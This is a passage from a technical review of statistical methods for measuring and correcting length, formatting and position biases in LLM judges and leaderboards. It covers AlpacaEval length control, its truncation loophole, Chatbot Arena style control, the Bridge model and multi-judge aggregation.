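In their pools, λ is 1, N is 30, 1/τ² is 0.1 and about half of the answers are elaborated, so Var(x) is 0.25 and the last term is only 0.003. The width of the prior on c therefore hardly matters. The estimate is 99% of the difference in average apparent quality between elaborated and terse answers, so nearly all of that difference counts as bias rather than quality. The estimate is right if true quality is uncorrelated with elaboration.

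For example, suppose the elaborated answers are ahead by 1.0 on average, which gives a bias estimate of 0.99. The estimate is about right if they are no better than the terse ones. But if they are better by 0.6 and the judge adds only 0.4, the verdicts and the estimate are the same, and the correction removes 0.6 of real quality.

In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and the covariate rose. It began to do harm at a correlation of 0.22 when the judge's true bias was weak (c = 0.5) and at 0.60 when the bias was strong (c = 3). Changing 1/τ² by a factor of 100 only moved this threshold between 0.45 and 0.51. On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to have higher human scores, the corrected model found 43% of the best summaries, while the uncorrected model found 52%.

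Estimating τ from the verdicts doesn't solve the problem, since it only selects another of the combinations that fit equally well. A narrow prior on c can't show that a judge is unbiased either, because using one assumes that conclusion from the start.

### Why position bias is different

An answer's length is fixed, but its position can change, so the judge can compare the same pair of answers in both orders. Let d be the difference in apparent quality between A and B, and let κ be the judge's bias toward the answer shown first. The logit of A winning is d + κ when A comes first and d − κ when it comes second. The average of the two logits is d, and half their difference is κ. If A wins 73% of the time in first place and 50% in second place, the logits are about 1 and 0, so d and κ are both about 0.5.

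Xu and colleagues' values of κ therefore measure a property of the judges, unlike their values of c from the same fits. They range from 1.74 in favour of the first answer (DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B) to 2.40 in favour of the second (DeepSeek-chat). With a bonus of 2.40 for second place, the first of two equally good answers wins 8% of the time.

Showing every pair in both orders is the safest design, but a random order for each pair also identifies κ. If the same baseline answer always comes first, κ can't be identified, because it appears only in a sum with the baseline's quality.

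We can estimate κ because position varies while the qualities of the answers stay the same. Similarly, leaderboard regressions can estimate a length term because they give each model one strength across many answers of different lengths, but this requires assumptions about how those answers differ in quality.

### What human labels add

Human ratings provide a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. The model by Maia Polo and colleagues links the two latent scores by

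Z^l = βZ^h + γX

where β is the judge's sensitivity to what people value and γ is the gap coefficient. Solving for the human score gives

Z^h = (1/β) × Z^l − (γ/β) × X

The right-hand side contains only the judge's score, the covariate and two coefficients, so the answers no longer have free quality parameters that could absorb the bias. The analyst regresses the human ratings on the judge's score and the covariate, with coefficients a and b respectively. Then β = 1/a and γ = −b/a.

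Suppose people rate answers as satisfactory or not. Among answers with the same judge score, they rate 50% of the terse ones and 38% of the elaborated ones as satisfactory, a difference of −0.5 logits, so b = −0.5. If each extra unit of judge score raises the log-odds of a satisfactory rating by 0.5, then a = 0.5. This gives β = 2 and γ = 1, so the judge scores elaborated answers one unit higher than human preference implies.

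Human ratings identify γ but not c. In the example with two answers, 62% of people would choose A if they judged by quality alone and A's quality were higher by 0.5. If only 38% chose A, B might be the better answer, or people might share the judge's preference for elaboration. We can't tell which from the ratings, but we don't need to know this to correct the judge's scores toward human ratings.

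Maia Polo and colleagues state two formal conditions for estimating the coefficients. The first is that the averaged likelihood equations have a single solution. The second is that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, is positive definite. In practice, these conditions amount to four requirements.

- No covariate can be an exact linear combination of the other covariates and the judge's score. If a judge rated answers purely by length, its score and the length covariate would be the same variable, and human ratings couldn't show how much weight belongs to each.
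- The covariates and the human ratings have to vary in the labelled data. If no labelled answer has a code block, its coefficient is unknown. If people give every answer with a code block the top rating, and other answers get mixed ratings, the estimate grows without limit.
- The judge's score has to carry information about human ratings beyond what the covariates provide. Since γ = −b/a, it becomes unstable as a approaches zero. With b = −0.1, γ is 1 if a is 0.10 but 2 if a is 0.05, and a few hundred labels may not be enough to tell these values of a apart. Predictions of human ratings suffer less, because they use a and b directly.
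- The latent scores need a fixed origin and scale. Adding 1 to every judge score and every judge threshold changes no probability, so Maia Polo and colleagues set the judge's first threshold to zero. On the human side, the thresholds take the place of an intercept. The logistic function sets the scale, since one unit of the human latent score is always one logit.

To test whether the method recovers a known bias, Maia Polo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as both the judge and the stand-in for the human rater on BigGen Bench. They then subtracted a formatting feature from the judge's latent scores, which should give that feature a coefficient of −1. The coefficient for bold and italic text went from −0.26 (standard error 0.21) to −1.26, and the coefficients for headers and lists did not change.

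Subtracting a covariate from the judge's score lowers that covariate's coefficient by exactly 1 in any dataset, because the regression already includes the covariate and adjusts its weight. Finding this drop therefore shows that the software works, but it is weak evidence that the model describes real judges.

In the second, more realistic test, the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with a certain feature. With an instruction against lists, the coefficient for lists fell to −5.66. With an instruction against headers, the coefficient for headers was −1.01 with a standard error of 0.71, while the one for lists was −3.06. Maia Polo and colleagues explain that the model tends to penalise lists under any of these instructions. That is plausible, but headers and lists also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

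Even when all four requirements hold, γ describes only an association. Maia Polo and colleagues did not experimentally vary the features, and they warn that unmeasured variables may influence the coefficients. If people value humour more than the judge does and longer answers are funnier, a model without a humour covariate attributes part of that difference to length.

### The same content in two forms

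Paired rendering varies the feature deliberately and needs no human labels. The judge compares two answers that have the same content but differ in presentation, such as a terse and an elaborated version. The model assigns both the same quality, so quality cancels out. The logit of the elaborated version winning is c + κ if it comes first and c − κ if it comes second, where c is the judge's bias toward the elaborated version and κ is its bias toward the first answer. If the elaborated version wins 88% of the time in first place and 73% in second place, the logits are about 2 and 1, so c is about 1.5 and κ is about 0.5.

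Xu and colleagues built pools of 15 base contents from their bank of statements about the Moon. Each content had a terse and an elaborated version, giving 30 answers and 870 ordered comparisons per pool. Four open-weight judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, each judged six pools, for 24 pools and 20,880 verdicts in total.

They then analysed the same verdicts in two ways. Giving each of the 30 answers its own quality left the profile for c completely flat, as before. Giving both versions of a content one shared quality reduced the model to 17 parameters with a rank of 16, so the only remaining ambiguity was the harmless constant. This held in all 24 pools.

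The advantage grows with the number of contents. The last two rows of this table show how much the fit varies as c moves by up to 1 from its estimate, in nats:

| Base contents | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered comparisons | 240 | 870 | 2,450 | 6,320 |
| Each version has its own quality | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Both versions share a quality | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

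Even 10.8 nats is strong evidence, because it means the data are about 49,000 times as probable under the best value of c as under the worst value in the range. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent and the model is correct, so the true evidence is probably somewhat weaker.

With paired rendering, the prior still shrinks the estimate of c toward zero, but a weaker prior or more data reduces the shrinkage. With 40 contents and a weak prior on quality (λ = 0.2), the Bayesian estimate of c differed from the estimate without a prior by 0.09 on average. The difference was 0.30 with λ = 1 and 0.66 with λ = 5. This comparison requires the pairing, because unpaired data give no estimate of c without a prior.

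If c is the same for all answers, an analyst can estimate it by rendering only a subset of them twice, then subtract cx from the apparent quality of the rest to get their θ. The subset should answer the same kind of questions as the rest, since the effect of length can differ between tasks.

Paired rendering identifies c, the coefficient needed for presentation-free quality. Getting the gap coefficient, γ, from the same design would require people to compare the same pairs. Subtracting their preference for the elaborated version from the judge's would give γ, provided that people and the judge respond equally strongly to quality.

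### Whether a rewrite changes only the form

The method assumes that both versions have the same quality. If the elaborated version is better by Δ, the comparison within a pair measures c + Δ, so the estimate still mixes quality with bias, though to a lesser extent. For example, if c is 0.3 and the real improvement is 0.2, the estimate is 0.5, and the correction subtracts 0.2 too much from every elaborated answer.

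In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the two versions have equal quality by definition, because the added clauses contain no statements that count toward quality. Real answers have no such definition, so rewriting one to change a feature may also change its quality, and that risk depends on the feature.

Removing bold formatting with a program changes no words, so it is almost purely a change of form. Removing headers and bullet points usually doesn't affect quality either, although it may make long instructions harder to follow. Turning a table into a paragraph or deleting the indentation from Python code can make an answer worse, so a judge's preference for the original may reflect quality rather than bias.

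Length is harder to change without also changing quality. Filler adds no content, but judges penalise it when it is obvious, so the test would measure that penalty instead of the effect of length. A natural elaboration adds examples, reasons or caveats, some of which readers may need. Changing the tone can also change the claims. For example, "this drug works brilliantly" is a stronger claim than "this drug works".

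*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset that shows why quality and bias can be hard to separate. GPT-4 had edited answers by adding either emojis and formatting or a fake citation, and both edits count as stylistic because they leave the rest of the answer correct. But a fake citation is a false statement, so a judge that lowers the score for it is penalizing a real defect.

When a language model does the rewriting, it can also correct a mistake, drop a qualification or add a fact. The same model should write both versions, because otherwise the comparison includes the judge's reaction to the rewriter's style. People should also check a sample of pairs for differences between the claims in the two versions, ideally without knowing which version the judge preferred. If the differences are mostly in one direction, the estimate of c is biased in that direction.

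### Several judges and no labels

Some methods try to recover quality by combining several judges, without human labels or rewrites. Disagreements between judges can show that one rewards elaboration more than another, but not how much either rewards it, because the earlier proof also applies to panels. Suppose all judges perceive the same quality θ and each judge k adds its own bonus c(k) per unit of x. Adding δx to every quality and subtracting δ from every judge's bonus leaves all verdicts unchanged.

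The data identify the differences between the judges' bonuses but not their common level. Suppose one judge scores elaborated answers 1.0 higher and another scores them 0.4 higher. The bonuses could be 1.0 and 0.4, with no difference in quality, or they could equally be 0.6 and 0, with elaborated answers truly better by 0.4. To separate quality from bias here, a method has to assume additional structure.

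Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, assume that judges differ only in how sharply they distinguish between models. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, judge k prefers model i to model j with probability

σ(a(k) × (s(i) − s(j)))

where s is a model's strength and a(k) is the judge's discrimination. For a difference in strength of 0.5, a judge with a = 2 picks the stronger model 73% of the time, and a judge with a = 0.2 only 52%. If at least two models differ in strength and every judge compares every pair, the verdicts determine all the parameters up to a shift and a scale. Xu, Tan and colleagues remove that freedom by making the strengths, and the logarithms of the discriminations, sum to zero. They report better agreement with human preferences than when all judges count equally.

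The model has no term for a bias that judges share. If they all favour wordy models, wordiness becomes part of s. A judge without this bias would then disagree with the ranking more often, so the model could assign it a low discrimination and give it less weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues say that discrimination is relative to the ranking the model has learned and doesn't measure correctness.

In their simulations, the new model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time, while the standard model's contained them less often as the number of comparisons grew. However, the simulated judges differed only in discrimination. If the judges shared a bias, the new model's intervals would also shrink around the wrong values.

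CARE, the method by Zhao and colleagues, allows for shared biases. It treats the judges' scores as the result of several hidden factors, one of which is quality. The version for continuous scores splits the correlations between judges into a part due to direct links between particular judges and a part due to the hidden factors. It then extracts the factors from the second part.

The correlations between judges' scores aren't enough to determine which factors each judge responds to. Suppose judge 1 responds only to quality, with a weight of 1, and judge 2 has weights of 0.6 on quality and 0.8 on length. If quality and length are independent and each has a variance of 1, each judge's score also has a variance of 1, and the covariance between the scores is 0.6. Swapping the judges' weights leaves the variances and covariance unchanged, so the correlations can't show which judge has the length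 bias.

Zhao and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the factors are independent, differ in strength and have orthogonal weights. Weights are orthogonal if multiplying each judge's weight on quality by its weight on length and adding up the products gives zero. This assumption fails in the case that matters most, when every judge values quality and rewards length, because all the products are then positive and can't add up to zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real data often violate the assumption, and they offer an adjustment that subtracts the other factors from the quality factor. In simulations, the adjustment improved the estimates when the factors overlapped but made them slightly worse when the factors were orthogonal.

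A second version of CARE, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, does not need the orthogonality assumption. It identifies the factors from the joint pattern of scores across three groups of judges, which must be independent of one another once quality and the bias factor are known. Both versions still need a way to tell which factor is quality.

By default, CARE uses the factor with the strongest common influence on the judges as its estimate of quality. If a preference for polished writing influences their scores more than quality does, the estimate will measure that preference instead. One fallback rule favors a factor that affects all judges about equally, but a bias shared by the whole panel also meets that criterion. The other fallback uses a small set of answers with human ratings, which provide information that the judges' scores don't contain.

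CARE still often improves on simpler ways of combining judges. With 11 to 20 small judges, it had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, up to 26.8% lower than majority voting. It was also the most accurate method on five of six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences. But the gains depended on the version, and the correlation-based one was less accurate than a plain average on three of those six datasets, by 9 percentage points in the worst case.

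The edited answers give a more direct test of shared bias. Adding emojis and formatting changed the judges' average score by 0.506 points on a 10-point scale and CARE's combined score by 0.375. Adding fake citations changed them by 0.325 and 0.233. CARE therefore reduced the effect of each edit by a little more than a quarter.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the dependence between judges directly. For yes-or-no labels, each judge has a tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges has a coupling, which is positive if the two vote yes together more often than the true label explains. An iterative procedure alternates between estimating the unknown labels and refitting the model. With six judges, its accuracy was 90% for the relevance of a passage to a question, 79% for toxicity and 68% for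 spotting incorrect summaries, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that treated the judges as independent.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that assuming independence can cause errors that adding more judges doesn't remove. In their example, each judge is right more often than not, but most of the panel votes no on some of the positive items. A method that treats the votes as independent labels those items negative with near certainty. If this happens on 15% of the positive items and half of all items are positive, the error rate approaches 7.5% as the panel grows.

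The best possible rule makes almost no errors in this example, but only because the judges agree strongly on positive items and not on negative ones. Strong agreement therefore marks an item as positive, whether the judges vote yes or no. A panel biased toward elaborate answers may not show this pattern, because it can agree just as strongly on elaborate bad answers as on good ones. The theory also covers only the ideal rule, not the procedure that estimates it, and Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the fitted model on a small labelled set.

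A panel is more useful once one judge's bias is known. The verdicts already identify the differences between the judges' bonuses, so measuring c for one judge by paired rendering also determines c for the others. If the judge that favoured elaborated answers by 1.0 has a c of 0.6, the other judge's c must be 0, and the remaining 0.4 is quality. This assumes that the judges agree about quality and differ only in their bonuses, so it is worth repeating the measurement with a second judge.

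## Correcting a judge without human labels

Leaderboards rarely have human ratings or paired renderings, but a regression can still estimate a length effect if it assigns each model a single strength across all its answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to correct an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena soon applied it to human votes. The correction is easy to apply, but it depends on an assumption about quality that can't be tested with the verdicts.

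### The AlpacaEval regression

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because they had found similar biases in human judgements. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could exploit the judge's length bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

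Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Their logistic regression has three terms:

logit P(the judge prefers the model's answer) = s + v × tanh(ΔL / sd) + w × d

- The model term, s, is the model's strength relative to the baseline.
- In the length term, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, sd is the standard deviation of these differences, and v is the length coefficient. The hyperbolic tangent is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and never exceeds 1.
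- In the instruction term, d is how easy the baseline is to beat on this instruction, and w is how strongly that affects this particular model.

The instruction values have to be the same for every model, so the fitting takes place in stages:

1. Fit all models together with w fixed at 1, and keep only the estimates of d.
2. For each model separately, hold d fixed and estimate s, v and w from that model's 805 verdicts.
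3. Set the length term to zero, compute the win probability for each instruction and average the results.

The second stage handles each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change existing scores. With 120 models, the leaderboard has 1,165 parameters, estimated from 96,600 verdicts. A penalty on large coefficients guards against overfitting when there are fewer verdicts.

Suppose a model has s = −0.3 and v = 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The logit is −0.3 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.31, which gives a win probability of 0.58. Controlling for length removes the length term, so the logit falls to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the probability would be 0.62 with the length term and still 0.43 without it.

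After the correction, a model compared with itself still scores 50%, and the two sides of any comparison still add up to 100%, as with an ordinary win rate. These properties hold because the length term is zero when both answers are equally long and changes sign when the two models swap roles. Most other corrections, such as dividing the win rate by answer length, lose these properties.

### How well the control worked

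Dubois and colleagues first tested whether a developer could still raise a score by changing the prompt. They asked the models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates with those under the standard prompt.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
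| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

The baseline's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before control and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. For Mixtral, the effect of the prompt almost disappeared. But Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by switching from concise to verbose answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly in percentage points, although it shrank relative to the score. It isn't clear how much of the range should remain, since a model that tries to be brief may also leave out something useful.

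The second test compared the judge's ranking of 38 models with their ranking by human votes in Chatbot Arena. Length control raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for this increase was 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold. The votes were not adjusted for length, so the improvement suggests that this judge rewarded length more than voters did. Researchers dispute whether that is true of judges in general.

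The 0.98 correlation also depends on which models are compared. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, compared several benchmarks on 20 of the top models in the Arena and found a correlation of only 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Strong models are closer together, so their order is harder to reproduce.

Controlling for length mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained on preference data. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, for example, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues point out that this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

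### The truncation attack

Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that are much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The truncated answers lose, while the intact ones often win. The regression attributes the losses to shortness, so setting the length term to zero removes them.

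For example, suppose the developer leaves 10% of the answers intact, which win 70% of the time, and truncates the others, which win 1% of the time. The raw win rate is 7.9%. But the model wins 70% of the time at equal length, so an unrestricted regression predicts a win rate of about 70% for all instructions.

When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled one was 25.9%. Their defence is a weak regularisation penalty on v, the length coefficient, so that the fit attributes poor results to a low s first and only the remainder to length. The penalty reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate, and had no noticeable effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated.

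The same problem could arise without any cheating. A model that refuses many requests in a single sentence would lose those comparisons, and length control would partly offset those losses because the refusals are so short.

Dubois and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference.

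| Method | Points gained by truncation | Variation across concise, standard and verbose prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The length-balanced version is the easiest to cheat because a handful of good long answers can count for half of the score. Length normalisation is least affected by truncation, but it is worse on the other two measures and its result is harder to interpret as a win rate.

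### What a shared strength assumes

Xu and colleagues proved that the length effect can't be estimated from the verdicts if every answer has its own free quality parameter. AlpacaEval avoids this problem by using the same s for all 805 answers from a model. Suppose the model in the earlier example wins 43% of the time when its answers are as long as the baseline's and 58% of the time when they are one standard deviation longer, on instructions of equal difficulty. The logits differ by 0.61, and dividing by 0.76 gives v = 0.8.

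This works only if the length difference varies enough. If a model's answers are on average 600 words longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 200, most of the standardised differences lie between 2 and 4, where the hyperbolic tangent rises only from 0.96 to 1.00. The length term is then almost constant and nearly indistinguishable from s, so the penalty largely determines how much of the model's success is attributed to length. Almost none of the model's answers are the same length as the baseline's, so there is also little direct evidence of how it would do without its length advantage.

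Using a shared strength requires assuming that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. The instruction term relaxes this assumption slightly, because it accounts for instructions on which all models do well or badly against the baseline. But it can't account for a particular model's answer to a particular instruction being longer because it contains more useful content.

In the example, v = 0.8 could consist of a bias of 0.3 and a real improvement of 0.5. The correction should remove only the bias, which leaves a logit of −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.08 and a win probability of 0.52. Length control gives 0.43 instead, so it ranks a slightly better answer as worse. The error can go the other way. If a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its longer answers are worse, and v underestimates the judge's bias.

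A further assumption is that the effect of length within a model also applies to differences between models. One model may write more on some questions because they need longer answers, while another pads all its answers because its training rewarded length. A length coefficient estimated from the first kind of variation may be wrong for the second. Residualisation, which regresses a judge's scores on length and keeps the residuals, also assumes that quality is unrelated to length, and it usually doesn't even include a separate strength term for each model.

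Xu and colleagues tested a related correction on their answers about the Moon, which were designed so that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The task was to find the five best answers out of 30. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the correction raised the share found from 50% to 82%, and four other biased judges improved by at least 20 percentage points. Frontier models, which showed little of this bias, gained nothing. For a simulated judge with no bias, the correction lowered the share from 86% to 79% even though its assumption held, because the estimated coefficient was not exactly zero.

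### When length is part of the answer

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a variable on the causal path from the model to the verdict. Changing the model changes the length of the answer, and the length changes the verdict. The model's direct effect is its influence on the verdict through everything except length. Length control estimates a controlled direct effect, the effect of replacing the baseline with the model while holding the length difference at zero.

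A regression can correctly estimate the effect of length on the verdict only if nothing unmeasured affects both, but thoroughness does. Suppose someone asks why their car won't start. One answer suggests a flat battery, and the other also covers the starter motor and the fuel pump and explains how to check each. The second answer is longer because it contains more, and a judge may prefer it for the same reason.

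"The same length" is also ambiguous here. An editor could shorten the second answer by tightening the sentences or by deleting two of the three causes, and the judge would probably react very differently to each. The regression does not specify which edit the counterfactual involves. One of Dubois and colleagues' simplifying assumptions is that we want to compare answers as if they had the same length.

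*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) develops this objection by dividing quality into desirability, which covers properties such as trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does depend on length and is represented by conditional entropy. On this account, a judge that prefers longer answers may be responding to the information in them, and setting the length term to zero removes credit for that information as well as for padding. But more information isn't always more useful, so the objection doesn't justify the judge's whole preference for length.

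*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that length still mattered after control. It trained a version of Llama-3-8B to obey length limits, and the length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as the limits varied. Some of this variation may be leftover bias, and some may reflect answers that really were better at certain lengths. The paper proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, so that it is clear what a good answer should look like and a model can no longer gain by writing more than the user asked for.

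### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues suggested adding other biases to the regression as features. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang took this approach with human votes in *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced style control. It was published by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena. The post's regression is a Bradley–Terry model with four covariates: length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists.

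logit P(A beats B) = s(A) − s(B) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, (A − B) / (A + B), rescaled to a common unit. The ratio is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's length term would treat the two pairs alike. The ratio works less well for formatting, because it is 1 whether an answer with one header or one with twenty is compared to an answer with none.

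The leaderboard reports the strengths s, which describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Length had by far the largest coefficient, as these estimates show:

| Covariates in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

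One unit of length raises the odds of winning by 28%, and one unit of lists by only 3%. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Anyone who controlled for formatting alone would overestimate how much voters like it.

A small coefficient can still change a model's rank. The change in a model's score depends on both the coefficient and how much its style differs from that of the other models. Where many models have similar scores, a small change can move a model several places.

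| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On the Arena's subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th.

LMSYS calls length and formatting confounders, while Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator. The calculation is the same either way, but "mediator" is more accurate because the choice of model influences the style of an answer, not the reverse. The term also makes the drawback of the adjustment easier to see, since a model that uses a list to make its instructions clearer loses the credit for doing so.

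### Sentiment, loading time and later changes

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emojis to the covariates. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' responses into five categories from very negative to very positive. The coefficients were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004), and length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

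Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones. These raw win rates don't control for which models tend to write cheerfully, so they are weak evidence of the effect of tone. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to requests such as "Roast me", where users want an insult and vote for the chatbot that delivers one. The request then influences both the tone and the vote. A single coefficient for each tone can't capture this, and an interaction between tone and type of request would model it better.

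Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies style control to votes from ordinary conversations on the company's chat platform. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

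Scale AI also controls for the time an answer takes to load. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI hypothesizes that they associate a longer wait with deeper thought. Users may be partly right, so this control raises the same difficulty as controlling for length. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the extra thinking produced better answers, part of that drop penalizes the model for quality.

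Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, was still using style control in 2026. In the forum thread *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that the published style-controlled data lacked a recent Gemini model shown on the website, and Arena's staff updated the file. LMArena has also released the code as Arena-Rank, a Python package that fits Bradley–Terry models with or without covariates.

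Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records changes to the method. In August 2025, the leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from comparisons that interrupt a conversation with a single model. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a covariate for each bias, and these work in the regression in the same way as length, although they are not features of the text.

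### Applying style control to an LLM judge

The regression is the same when the verdicts come from an LLM judge instead of voters. Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark introduced by Li, Chiang and colleagues, has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo first writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the evaluated model's answer with that of a baseline, GPT-4-0314, on a five-point scale. The judge compares each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgments per model, and a Bradley–Terry model combines them into a ranking. The project added style control later, according to its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*.

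The coefficients should come from the judge's own verdicts, because a judge may weight length and formatting differently than voters do. If the corrected ranking is meant to show performance without the effect of style, the natural comparison is with a style-controlled ranking of human votes. Comparing it with raw votes would count the voters' preference for style as an error in the judge.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while Chatbot Arena uses the same coefficients for all models. A shared coefficient is much harder to manipulate by truncation, because one model's answers barely affect it. With a coefficient of 0.25, a model gains only 0.75 logits if its answers are three units shorter than its rivals'. But the correction is wrong for any model whose extra length has an unusual effect, for instance because it is mostly padding.

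AlpacaEval's version is also still in use. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted the same three terms, including the hyperbolic tangent, when using an LLM judge to compare personalised answers.

Automatic judges can also learn their length preference from people. In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEvals, which rank models with reward models based on millions of users' preferences (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). A reward model is a network that scores answers. One that learns to predict votes will also learn the voters' taste for length and formatting, unless its developers control for style during training or in the final ranking.

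## Fitting the correction to human ratings

Length control works without human ratings because it assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If people have rated some of the answers, an analyst can drop this assumption and estimate how much more or less the judge rewards length than people do. The best-documented method is the Bridge model, which Maia Polo and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Most of its unusual steps turn the judge's output into a latent score, after which the fit is an ordinary ordered logit.

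### The Bridge model

Bridge assumes that human and judge ratings both follow ordered logits. On a scale from 0 to K, the probabilities of a rating of k or lower are

P(human rating ≤ k) = σ(αₖ₊₁ − Z^h)

P(judge rating ≤ k) = σ(ηₖ₊₁ − Z^l)

where the α are the human thresholds and the η (eta) are the judge's. An equation with one gap coefficient γ for each covariate X links the two latent scores:

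Z^l = βZ^h + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

The sum of the covariate terms is often written γ'X. If β is above 1, the judge's scores magnify differences in human preference, so its probabilities tend to be too extreme. The equation has no error term, so it implies that two answers with the same human score and the same covariates always get the same judge score, which isn't true of any real judge.

The difficulty is that nobody observes Z^h, since a person gives a rating and not a latent score. Maia Polo and colleagues get around this with a procedure they call the logit trick:

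1. Obtain the judge's probability of each possible rating, for every answer or pair of answers.
2. Find the latent scores Z^l and thresholds η that best reproduce these probabilities, with the first threshold set to 0.
3. Regress the human ratings on Z^l and the covariates.

Human ratings are only necessary for step 3, so the first two steps can include answers that nobody has rated.

### From probabilities to latent scores

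With only two ratings, step 2 is a single calculation. The only threshold is 0, so Z^l is the logit of the judge's probability of the higher rating. The trick is named after this logit.

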